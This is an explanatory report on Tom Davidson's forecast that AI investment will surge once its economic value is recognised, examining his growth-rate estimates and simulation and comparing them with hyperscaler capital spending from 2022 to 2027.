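# How fast AI investment grows once its value is recognised

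## What is the claim that AI investment will surge once its value is recognised?

Investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is the money that firms, investors and governments spend on computer chips, the buildings and power supplies that serve them, and research to improve AI systems. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson argued that this investment was tiny compared with the value AI could create. Once powerful people and institutions saw the difference, he expected them to spend about as fast as the chip industry could absorb the money. He called that moment "wake up". This report calls it recognition, meaning the point at which governments, firms and investors act on AI's economic and strategic potential.

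The argument is part of Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), in which he asked how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He defined a cognitive task as any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely, so a plumber's diagnosis of a leak counts but turning the wrench does not. He weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020. In a slide deck, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he drew investment as part of a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the automation has more economic impact, that impact attracts more investment, and the investment pays for better AI.

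### Basic terms

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Inference is running the finished model to serve users or do work. Training compute largely determines what a model can do, and inference compute determines how many copies of it can work at once.

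Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. Davidson therefore counted effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If the software of 2025 needs a tenth of the FLOP that the software of 2020 needed for the same result, each FLOP counts as ten. For the largest training run,

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP.

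Gains in these quantities are so large that he measured them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten. He also gave growth as an instantaneous rate, where a quantity growing at rate g multiplies by e^g in a year. A rate of 40% therefore means growth of about 49% after a year, since e^0.4 is about 1.49. Instantaneous rates are convenient because they add when the quantities multiply. In one invented example, spending grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%. Effective compute, the product of the three, then grows at 110%, and takes about 13 years to grow by six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold.

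Companies record most AI investment as capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Their capex is only a rough proxy for AI investment. Nearly all of the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft quoted for 2025 was for AI and data centres, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), but Alphabet said only that "the majority" of its $75 billion was for servers and data centres. The proxy also misses private companies and firms outside the United States, as Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) notes.

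### The gap between value and spending

Davidson thought that AI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, and probably hundreds of trillions, even if it fell well short of matching people at everything. World output was then about $85 trillion a year, so a single doubling would add about $80 trillion. He compared this with the annual spending figures he could find.

| Annual spending, as Davidson gave it | Amount |
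|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole semiconductor industry | $550 billion |
| Semiconductor firms' capex | about $130 billion |
| Semiconductor research and development | about $70 billion |
| AI chips | probably about $20 billion |
| Research and development on AI chips | perhaps a few billion dollars |
| Workers writing advanced AI software | $10–100 billion |

Davidson put the gap at two to four orders of magnitude. A single doubling of world output is worth about 4,000 times what the world was spending on AI chips. He admitted that he had not examined these numbers closely, and several are guesses, but errors of a factor of two or three would make little difference to a gap that size. A more serious weakness is that the gap alone does not show that more spending is worthwhile, which depends on whether the extra money brings the value closer, and by how much.

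### What automating a fifth of cognitive work would add

Davidson worked out the value for a case in which AI takes over 20% of cognitive tasks and the people who did them move to the remaining 80%. Each remaining task then has 100/80 = 1.25 times as many workers, as though the labour force had grown by 25%. This larger effective labour force leads the economy to accumulate 25% more capital. Under the standard assumption of constant returns, 25% more labour and 25% more capital together produce 25% more output, which adds about $20 trillion a year to GDP.

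He made two corrections to the figure. It treats all labour as cognitive, but physical work stays with people, and correcting for this might halve the figure. AI would also probably do the automated tasks better and in greater volume than people did, which could double it. Applied separately, the corrections give a range from about 12% to 50%, and together they roughly cancel.

The summary published by the funder Open Philanthropy uses a cruder method. World GDP was then about $100 trillion and about half of it goes to labour, so a fifth of that work is worth about $10 trillion. This counts the wages of the replaced work but leaves out the extra capital. By either method, the total is hundreds of times the $20 billion spent on AI chips.

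Both results describe potential, and actual output would lag behind it. Davidson counted a task as automatable if adopting AI for it would be profitable and an organisation that made it a priority could finish the changes within a year. The 25% also depends on displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks.

The surge follows from this argument only if four premises hold. AI must be worth sums this large. Investors must be able to keep enough of that value to want to invest, and they must foresee it before it arrives. Industry must also be able to turn their money into working machines.

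### Whether the value is real

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on productivity differ widely. Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI will raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by less than 0.66% over ten years. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a literature review from the International Center for Law & Economics, attributes the low figure partly to Acemoglu capping the gain by the share of GDP in tasks that AI can perform. It also cites his separation of tasks with an objectively checkable result, which AI learns easily, from tasks that need judgement in context.

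This does not refute the 25%, because Davidson's calculation assumes AI that can readily do a fifth of all cognitive work, while Acemoglu's result is in effect a forecast that AI will profitably do far less than that within the decade. The dispute is over how many tasks will become automatable. If many do, ordinary growth models produce very large effects. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported that growth could exceed 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated in a model built at the research institute Epoch AI, though they called the model's default near-term path far too aggressive to be plausible.

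Direct measurements so far find real value, but on a much smaller scale. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50. Across 115 million users and twelve months, that comes to $172 billion a year in consumer surplus, the benefit people get beyond what they pay. The median was about $11, so a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the total. By July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* put the figure at $183 billion. All of the latest growth came from new users, since the value per user had slipped. These sums are about 1% of $20 trillion, but they cover one country and leave out what employers gain, so they are weak evidence about the ceiling.

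National statistics are even harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who led the Stanford work, sees evidence that AI is raising productivity in US data that show strong output growth alongside a downward revision of about 403,000 jobs. But the data are noisy, and The Decoder pointed out in *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* that building AI infrastructure could itself explain the growth. Wachter and Wachter (2026) give this explanation some support in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, which attributes about a fifth of US growth in the year to the end of 2025 to AI investment.

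### Whether investors can keep enough of it

A technology can be worth trillions to the world and still be a poor investment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their figure of $172 billion for American consumer surplus with an estimated $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue. They also cite William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept about 3% of the social returns to major technological advances in the later twentieth century. The $14.2 billion leaves out sales to businesses, which now bring in much of the revenue. In May 2026, Anthropic alone reported annualised revenue above $47 billion.

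The pessimistic case is that AI models become a commodity. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likens their makers to early railways and electricity companies, which built infrastructure at great cost, after which prices fell towards cost and the gains went to users. A model maker might escape this by owning part of what its customers produce, such as royalties on drugs its models help discover. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, documents early moves in that direction. He also calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined revenue of $2.79 trillion a year after ten years to justify the prices investors paid for their shares in spring 2026, on demanding assumptions about returns and margins, or $733 billion on generous ones.

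Capturing only a small share of AI's value is compatible with the investment surge Davidson predicted, and mainly affects how large the surge can get. Three per cent of $20 trillion is $600 billion a year, which would have justified many times the AI spending of 2022. But it is less than the roughly $800 billion that analysts expect US hyperscalers to spend on capex in 2026, and well short of the trillions a year that Davidson thought investment would reach. The share captured also matters less to a buyer who wants AI for something other than profit.

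### Who has to notice, and why they would pay

Davidson reasoned that recognition would come, at the latest, when AI was producing tens of trillions of dollars a year. He expected it much earlier, once impressive demonstrations showed that AI could take over large parts of cognitive work. The money might come from AI companies reinvesting their sales, or from outside investors attracted by the demonstrations. He set the trigger in his simulation at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. By his method, automating those tasks multiplies world output by 100/94, a gain of about 6%, worth roughly $5 trillion a year. The Open Philanthropy summary concedes that the model doesn't represent anyone's incentives and only makes rough assumptions about how spending changes before and after the trigger. No statistic records the percentage of tasks that AI could automate, so spending itself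 has to serve as evidence that recognition has begun.

Most of that evidence comes from technology firms. The five largest US spenders had capex of $155 billion in 2022, and forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter interpret this increase as a bet on a large jump in productivity, but other motives could also explain it. Firms may spend because a rival that reached transformative AI first would ruin them, or because they have few comparably attractive uses for their cash, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes cloud companies' capex as partly defensive, meant to avoid losing business customers and partnerships with model makers. A firm that fears a rival's transformative AI must believe such AI is possible, so its fear is a form of recognition. Protecting a cloud business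 is different, because a firm would not sensibly spend more on defending that business than it is worth.

Financiers want a return, and their willingness to fund AI matters more as the sums grow. Hyperscalers are raising debt on an unprecedented scale or redirecting their free cash flow to pay for data centres, chips and power, according to *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026). Lenders and shareholders who doubt the returns can raise the cost of that money or withhold it. But their investments are an imperfect measure of their confidence in those returns. Peterson notes that some investors in OpenAI and Anthropic also sell them computing services, so they gain from those sales as well as from their shares.

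Davidson listed the governments of powerful nations and their militaries as key actors, alongside the leaders of large technology companies. A state that wants a military or intelligence advantage does not need to recover its spending from customers, so it could keep investing where a company would stop. Davidson thought that governments, investors and chipmakers already knew AI was strategically important but, judging by their budgets, still greatly underestimated it.

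Chipmakers see little of AI's value themselves, but they sell to the people who have recognised it. To build a new factory, they must believe that demand will last for the years it takes to construct and pay off. Buyers' enthusiasm is therefore not enough to get factories built if chipmakers expect it to pass.

### Whether supply can respond

Turning money into running chips takes a chain of firms. A company such as Nvidia designs the processor, and a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, manufactures it. Leading-edge logic, meaning processors made with the most advanced processes, usually comes from fabs owned by the Taiwanese company TSMC. These fabs print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Other firms make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and supply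 it with data. Advanced packaging, such as TSMC's CoWoS, joins processor and memory into one unit. The finished units go into servers in a data centre, which needs cooling and a large, steady supply of electricity. A shortage at any of these steps can leave the money spent on the others idle.

Davidson expected this chain to become the binding limit. Once AI's value was recognised, he wrote, the world's total compute would depend on how quickly industry could design and manufacture better chips, rather than on willingness to pay. He found estimates of two to five years for building a fab, and guessed that chip output would double about every three years. For simplicity, he treated growth in spending as growth in the number of chips, ignoring the likely rise in prices from a rush of buyers. Actual spending could therefore grow faster than he forecast without adding more compute, because buyers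 would be paying more for the same chips.

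## How fast was spending forecast to grow after recognition?

Because Davidson expected chip production to be the limit after recognition, his forecast is an estimate of how quickly industry can expand for buyers who will pay almost any price. He worked it out in section 4 of the *Takeoff speeds report*, and called the numbers "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". He split the cost of the largest training run into two parts:

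spending on the largest run = world spending on compute × share of world compute used by that run.

He estimated that world spending would grow at 22% a year and the share at 75%. These are instantaneous rates, so they add: spending on the largest run at first grows at 97%, which multiplies it by about 2.6 each year. Once the share stops rising, spending grows at 22%, which multiplies it by about 1.25 each year. He made separate estimates for research budgets.

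| What grows after recognition | Instantaneous rate | Multiple per year | Range Davidson allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| World spending on compute | 22% | 1.25 | 10–40% |
| Share used by the largest run | 75% | 2.1 | 55–450% |
| Spending on the largest run, at first | 97% | 2.6 | not given |
| Hardware research money | 17% | 1.19 | 8–35% |
| Software research money | 25% | 1.28 | 15–40% |

### Where the 22% comes from

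Nobody had measured how fast chip production can grow when the whole world wants more of it, so in the *Takeoff speeds report* Davidson drew a range from each of four loosely comparable cases.

| Comparison | Observed growth rate | Range he took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor industry revenue | 6% (2012–20), 18% (2018–20) | 5–20% |
| TSMC revenue | 14% (2011–21), 29% (2019–21) | 15–30% |
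| Munitions output in the Second World War | mostly 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a fab, two to five years | 14–35%, if fabs double in that time | 10–25% |

He gave the industry's revenue the least weight, because ordinary demand had limited its growth and demand would be much higher after recognition. TSMC seemed more informative, because a single company can also grow by taking orders from its rivals, so a weak market limits it less. Munitions were an example of an industry expanding under very large demand, but he ignored the upper part of their range because arms makers had often refitted existing factories, and ordinary factories can't be converted to make leading-edge chips.

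The fab figure assumes that the people who run each existing fab can help to build one more while training its staff, so the number of fabs doubles in the time it takes to build one. Doubling in five years is a growth rate of 14%, and doubling in two years is 35%. Davidson thought this aggressive and lowered the range.

The final estimate of about 22% is the average of the midpoints for TSMC (22.5%), munitions (25%) and fabs (17.5%). He thought growth below 10% was too slow for a world doing its best to make chips. Growth above 40% would mean doubling production in under 21 months, which he doubted was possible with such a complex process and so few specialised workers.

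These comparisons are weak, with errors in both directions. TSMC could win customers and hire engineers from other chipmakers, but the industry as a whole can't grow that way. TSMC's workforce grew at only 8% a year, and Davidson doubted that output could keep growing at 30% without faster hiring. But he found that TSMC's capex was growing at 35% between 2018 and 2022, which suggested that higher prices were not the main reason revenue rose.

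The munitions case is also an imperfect comparison because wartime governments ordered the shells and paid for them, whereas a chipmaker bears the risk of a new fab itself. Wartime growth is therefore a better guide to a surge led by states than to one led by companies. Doubling the number of fabs would also require twice as many machines from suppliers such as ASML. On the other hand, the method leaves out any extra output from existing fabs. None of the four cases covers data centres or electricity.

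Davidson's adjustments made a modest difference. Without them, averaging the midpoints of the observed ranges for the same three cases gives about 26%. The width of his plausible range matters far more. Over ten years, spending would multiply by 2.7 at 10% growth, by 9 at 22% and by 55 at 40%.

All four cases also describe expansion without a major interruption to supply. In *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*, Trent Kannegieter argued that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would set AI development back by about 20 months, until another firm caught up with TSMC. Such a shock could temporarily push growth below 10% even if everyone involved were trying to expand.

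### Chips are not the same as dollars

Davidson left out rising chip prices, so the 22% is closer to a forecast of growth in chip production than in world AI spending. His simulation also does not separate compute used for AI from compute used for other purposes, which the *Takeoff speeds report* calls a weakness.

By Davidson's figures, AI chips made up under 4% of semiconductor revenue, so chipmakers could in principle have increased AI chip sales more than twentyfold by making fewer other chips, without increasing total sales. Davidson knew that the AI chip market was growing at about 30%, but he left that figure out because he thought the growth came from displacing other chips and not from new capacity. Leaving it out is reasonable for a forecast of total chip production, but displacement still counts as growth in AI investment.

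Dollar spending on AI could therefore grow much faster than 22% for years without showing that he was wrong about production. Capex at the five largest US technology spenders, for instance, is on course to grow about 40% a year between 2022 and 2026.

### The largest training run

The 97% rate has the opposite limitation, since it describes a single project. If one developer buys chips that others would have used, the cost of the largest run can rise a hundredfold while the world's total AI spending barely changes. Davidson imagined one buyer making a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and training a model with a hundred times more compute than any before it.

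The fast phase can last longer if the largest training run starts out using a smaller share of the world's computing capacity. For the *Takeoff speeds report*, Drew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology spent about ten hours estimating that capacity. His estimate was about 2×10^28 FLOP a year for separate graphics processors, or about ten times that including processors in devices such as phones. Davidson assumed that one run could realistically use at most a tenth of a year's total, for example by taking 30% of the world's compute for four months. The largest publicly known run in July 2022 had used about 2×10^24 FLOP, so runs could grow a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before reaching that limit.

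He expected developers to use up much of this room before recognition. He guessed that by 2030 spending on the largest run would have grown about 400-fold, from roughly $10 million to $4 billion, while world compute would have grown only about fivefold. The share could then rise another 10- to 100-fold. At a rate of 75%, that would take about three to six years, which is how long the 97% phase would last.

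Davidson was inconsistent about the 75%. He began with the period from 2012 to 2018, when the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold, a rate of 210%. He subtracted 30% for cheaper compute and 30% for growth in world spending, leaving 150% for the share. He expected slower growth in future, because spreading one run across many more chips would need difficult new engineering, and guessed that the share would rise tenfold every two years, a rate of about 110%. But he used 75% when he summed up the section.

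The same confusion appears in his summary, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), where the share grows "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)". Tripling every year is a continuous growth rate of 110%, while 72% is only about a doubling. He probably revised the estimate without correcting every passage. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* remarks that the report's sections seem to have been written over time, each with a slightly different conceptual framework.

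With 110%, spending on the largest run would initially grow at 132%, or about 3.7 times a year instead of 2.6. The practical effect is smaller than it sounds, because the share stops at the same ceiling either way. A tenfold rise, if there is room for one, would take two years instead of three.

### Research on chips and algorithms

Davidson expected recognition to raise research budgets as well. To turn research money into better hardware he used a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on all the research done so far and each improvement is harder to find than the last. The model has one main number, r:

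r = growth rate of compute per dollar ÷ growth rate of cumulative research spending.

An r of 5 means that compute per dollar doubles five times whenever cumulative research spending doubles. From 1970 to 2018, cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew 7.9% a year after inflation and compute per dollar grew 53% a year, so r was 6.7. For 2008 to 2018 alone, it was 4.3. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson chose 5.2, the value for graphics processors between 2006 and 2022. In his simulation, he also made r fall as chips approached physical limits.

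Davidson estimated that research budgets could grow at 17% a year, compared with a recent rate of 4–5% for the semiconductor industry. US defence research had grown at 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research at 36% from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Among companies facing strong demand, ASML's research budget grew at 17% a year and Nvidia's at 19% between 2016 and 2021, but TSMC's grew at only 4–5%. Davidson thought the field could recruit capable people from finance, physics and materials science.

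Multiplying the two numbers gives 5.2 × 17% = 88%, so compute per dollar would double about every nine months. This would eventually contribute far more to training than the 22% growth in chip production. But growth would take a long time to reach this rate, because r applies to cumulative spending, which already includes decades of past research and so changes slowly.

When research spending starts growing faster, the growth rate of cumulative spending takes years to catch up. Suppose spending has grown at 5% a year for a long time, so the cumulative total is about 20 times the current year's budget. If the budget suddenly begins to grow at 17% a year, the total still grows at only 5% at first. Its growth rate reaches about 10% after eight years and 14% after fifteen. Compute per dollar therefore keeps doubling about every three years at first, much as it did before recognition, and speeds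 up gradually. Davidson put the lag at more than ten years.

He suspected that this was too slow. Budgets might jump at once before settling into steady growth, which would shorten the lag. He reasoned that anyone planning to spend $1 trillion on compute for a single run should be willing to pay $500 billion for research that doubles what that money buys. But according to Davidson's summary, he doubted that the field could use so much extra money productively.

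The software estimate follows the same method with poorer data. Davidson's figures, based on counts of research authors, showed research inputs growing at 20% a year in computer vision and at 36–42% in two other fields. On one image-recognition benchmark, the compute needed for a fixed score had halved every 16 months, a rate of 52% a year. Dividing 52% by the 20% for computer vision gives an r of about 2.5. He halved this to 1.25, reasoning that researchers get quick feedback on an established benchmark and would improve more slowly at a task nobody has yet managed. With research money growing at 25% a year, algorithmic efficiency grows at 1.25 × 25% = 31%, or by a factor of about 1.36 a year.

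Recognition makes little difference to algorithmic efficiency, because in his account software research was already growing at 20%. The extra five percentage points add only about six points to the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Hardware research can accelerate much more, but the benefit arrives later. So in the first years after recognition, nearly all the acceleration comes from giving a single training run a larger share of the world's chips.

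### Ceilings on spending

None of these rates can continue indefinitely, so Davidson set limits. World spending on compute would grow until it reached about $10 trillion, or 10% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He started from wages, which make up around 60% of GDP, and reasoned that people might pay a comparable share to rent the chips that replace human brains. He cut this to 10% to allow for the other costs of running AI and for the chance that AI would cost less than the workers it replaced.

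An older figure of 30% still appears elsewhere in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Right after setting the limit at 10%, Davidson asks "Why 30%?" In a footnote, he combines the 30% with his assumption that one run can use a tenth of world compute, and concludes that the largest run could cost 3% of world GDP. His summary puts the limit for the largest run at about 1% of world GDP, as a 10% limit implies.

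The old figure also affects the ceiling for hardware research. Davidson took semiconductor revenue to be six times research spending, although his own figures give a ratio of nearly eight. He divided future chip revenue of $30 trillion (30% of GWP) by six to get $5 trillion a year for research. He then halved this to $2.5 trillion because the world spends only about $2 trillion a year on all research. The $2.5 trillion ceiling is about 35 times the $70 billion then spent on semiconductor research, enough for some 20 years of growth at 17%. The summary again gives a lower limit, 1% of world GDP.

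These discrepancies have little effect on his simulated dates. At 22% growth, spending takes only five years to triple from 10% to 30% of GWP, and most simulations reach full automation before spending reaches 10%. The discrepancies matter much more for estimating how large AI investment could become, since the limit could be either about $10 trillion or about $30 trillion a year.

### How recognition works in the simulation

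Davidson put these estimates into the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of the world economy that Epoch AI programmed. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, its core is three equations that turn labour, capital and effective compute into output, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. At every step the program calculates what percentage of tasks AI can do from the effective compute in the largest training run. Automating those tasks raises output and speeds up research, which increases the compute available at the next step.

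In this program, recognition happens all at once, at the 6% trigger. In Davidson's summary, spending on hardware research grows at about 4% before that point and 17% after it, while spending on software research grows at about 20% before and 25% after. After recognition, the largest run also uses a growing share of the world's chips, whereas between 2030 and recognition it only keeps pace with world compute. The share of the world's compute used for AI systems that do research also grows rapidly.

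The program sets spending on the largest run as a share of GDP, so GDP growth increases that spending further. If automation raises GDP growth from 3% to 7%, spending on the run grows four percentage points faster.

The date of recognition depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much compute each level of automation needs. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10^36 effective FLOP and 20% automation needs 10^32, a gap of four orders of magnitude. He assumed that the gap between 1% and 20% is always half as many orders of magnitude, which puts 1% at about 10^30. The 6% trigger for recognition therefore lies between 10^30 and 10^32, at least several hundred thousand times the effective compute of the largest training run in 2022.

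This means that investors in the simulation recognise AI's value sooner if the hardest tasks are harder to automate, though there is no obvious economic reason why they should. Suppose that full automation turns out to need 10^39 FLOP, while 20% automation still needs 10^32. The upper gap widens to seven orders of magnitude and the lower gap to three and a half, so the compute needed for 1% automation falls to about 3×10^28, and the 6% trigger falls too. Davidson made the two gaps move together so that he could describe the whole curve with one number, and he did not claim to have evidence for its exact shape.

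### What the simulation produced

With Davidson's best-guess inputs, AI takes about five years to go from readily automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. He also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. His summary gives a median of 2.9 years for this transition, with 80% of results between 0.8 and 12.5 years, and a median date of 2043 for full automation. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045.

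Rising investment accounts for only part of this speed. Without any help from AI in research or production, the simulation takes about 12 years to cross the same gap, so automation cuts the time by more than half. The rates of investment growth are also not among the seven inputs he lists as mattering most to the length of the transition. The difficulty of full automation came first, followed by the size of the gap between 20% and 100%. Errors in the 22% or 17% growth rates would therefore affect his conclusions about AI progress less than they would affect a forecast of how much money the world will spend.

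The results are also hard to test. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* wanted more validation and suggested starting the simulation in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. The reviewer acknowledged that Davidson had probably fitted some inputs to the period before 2022, which would make this test easier to pass. Spending since then would be a fairer test because the inputs were not fitted to it. The reviewer also suggested looking for surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

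### Investment without profit

The main objection to the forecast is that Davidson assumed the growth in investment instead of deriving it from the profit investors could make, and he accepts this objection. No firm in the simulation compares the cost of a data centre with the revenue it might bring in. Once AI passes the 6% mark, spending rises at the rates he chose, regardless of chip prices, interest rates or customers' willingness to pay.

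He would reply that profit matters little when supply is what limits investment. If AI is worth thousands of times what the world spends on it, buyers will want every chip the industry can make, and estimating their returns more exactly would not change how many they get. This argument is fair as long as private returns stay far above cost. It fails if competition passes most of the value to users, or if each additional chip earns much less than the one before. The simulation cannot show investors cutting back when returns fall that far, so it cannot produce a bust.

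The switch is also too sharp, because companies and governments are likely to recognise AI's value at different times. A government may decide to invest more for military reasons long before AI can do 6% of cognitive work. Davidson's fixed threshold makes the simulation easier to run but cannot represent such a staggered change. GATE, a later model from Epoch AI, does derive investment from its expected returns.

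Kannegieter raised a related problem in the *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023*. If automation raises GDP by less than Davidson expected, there will be less money to reinvest in AI. In the discussion that followed, Kannegieter agreed that investment could still grow if the world spent a larger share of GDP on AI. The weaker GDP growth is, the more the surge in investment depends on raising that share.

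### Two other forecasts

Davidson built on *Bio Anchors*, a 2020 report in which the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would become transformative. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's best guess was that spending on the largest training run would grow at 28% a year, doubling every two and a half years, until it reached 1% of US GDP, or about $200 billion. It would then grow at 3% a year, about as fast as the economy.

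Davidson's guess of $4 billion for the largest run in 2030 matches Cotra's projection. From there, Cotra's path takes about 14 years to reach $200 billion. Davidson's would take about seven if recognition came in 2030 and left room for a tenfold rise in the share. About seven years after that, it would pass $1 trillion, and Cotra's would have just reached its ceiling. Between the initial surge and that ceiling, spending grows slightly faster in Cotra's forecast than in Davidson's, at 28% compared with 22%. Davidson estimated that the faster growth in spending brings full automation forward by about two years compared with Cotra's forecast.

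Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast a much steeper rise in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected total AI investment to grow from about $150 billion in 2024 to about $8 trillion in 2030, passing $1 trillion a year around 2027. That is an instantaneous rate of about 66%, so spending would nearly double every year. He also expected a single training cluster to cost more than $1 trillion by 2030, which is the price of the equipment, not the cost of using it for one run.

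Aschenbrenner's forecast differs from Davidson's 22% partly because they counted different things. Aschenbrenner forecast spending on AI, which can grow by taking chips and electricity from other uses, while Davidson forecast growth in total chip production. Their largest sums are similar, since $8 trillion a year is close to Davidson's ceiling of 10% of GWP. But at 22% a year, the semiconductor industry's $550 billion of revenue would take about 13 years to grow to $10 trillion. Aschenbrenner expected AI investment to nearly reach that level in six years, from a much smaller base.

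## How fast has AI spending grown since 2022?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five largest US spenders, had combined capex of $155 billion in 2022 and will probably spend close to $800 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter compiled the yearly figures from company filings. For 2026, they added up forecasts from managers and analysts as of June. For 2027, they estimated spending from contracts, lease commitments and production plans because no company had given a formal budget.

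| Year | Capex of the five firms | Change on the year before | Share of US GDP | Share of US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | not given | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2023 | $150 billion | −3% | not given | not given |
| 2024 | $226 billion | +51% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | +69% | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | +98% | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | +44% | 3.4% | 19.2% |

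The shares are approximate because the firms' capex is worldwide, while GDP and fixed investment cover only the United States. Even so, telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s, and these five companies' capex is well above that share in 2026.

Company results from October 2026 raise the total slightly. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Adding the $65 billion that Wachter and Wachter expected from Oracle gives about $795 billion, or 2.5% of US GDP.

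Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its figure in October. It cut $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon and Alphabet both told investors to expect a large increase in 2027. Alphabet already had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, spread over several years. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together in 2027.

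The market research firm TrendForce counts four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) as well as the five American ones. In October it forecast that the nine firms' capital spending would reach $957 billion in 2026, up 106% on 2025, and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The American firms account for nearly 90% of the nine-firm total, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026).

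TrendForce has repeatedly raised its forecast of cloud providers' capital spending in 2026. *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion. TrendForce had raised this to $830 billion by May 2026, in *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), and it raised it again to $887 billion in August. The 2025 forecast left out ByteDance, but the Chinese firms are too small for this to explain much of the increase.

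### Why published totals differ

Much of the disagreement between published totals comes from how many firms they cover. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (March 2026) gave $495 billion for the year, but for only three companies. A less obvious cause is lease accounting, which can change the growth rate as well as the total. Some companies include new finance leases (long leases that accountants treat much like purchases) in capex, while others count only cash payments.

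Microsoft's capex growth depends heavily on whether finance leases are included or only cash payments are counted. In the third quarter of 2025, its capex was $34.9 billion including finance leases, but it paid only $19.4 billion in cash, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX*. A year later, the total was $45.2 billion, and 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9%*, put the cash payments at $39.4 billion. The total therefore grew by 30%, while cash payments grew by 103%.

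The same problem probably exaggerates the 98% jump that Wachter and Wachter show for 2026. Their 2026 figure for Microsoft, $175 billion, includes leases. Their 2025 figure is $65 billion for the fiscal year that ended in June. Growth figures on Platformonomics imply about $88 billion with leases for the same twelve months, so the $65 billion seems to leave out most new leases. Epoch AI avoided such mismatches in *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release, nearing half a trillion dollars* by taking cash spending and new finance leases from all five companies' filings, and found growth of about 70% a year since early 2023.

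$795 billion would be an increase of only about 60% over Epoch AI's total for 2025. That is probably too low, because most of the companies' own forecasts exclude new leases. A series from the fund manager Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, falls between the two, rising 87% from $416 billion to $777 billion. All of these sources show that spending rose very fast in 2026, but it may not have doubled.

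Capex also pays for things unrelated to AI. Amazon buys warehouses and robots, and its cloud business accounted for only two-thirds to three-quarters of its capex in the third quarter. The credit research firm CreditSights, in *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, put the AI share of hyperscaler capex at about 75%. The share was almost certainly lower in 2022, so growth in total capex understates growth in AI spending. If AI accounted for a third of the $155 billion in 2022 and three-quarters of the $755 billion in 2026, AI spending would have grown from about $52 billion to $566 billion, an instantaneous rate of 60% a year, compared with 40% for total capex.

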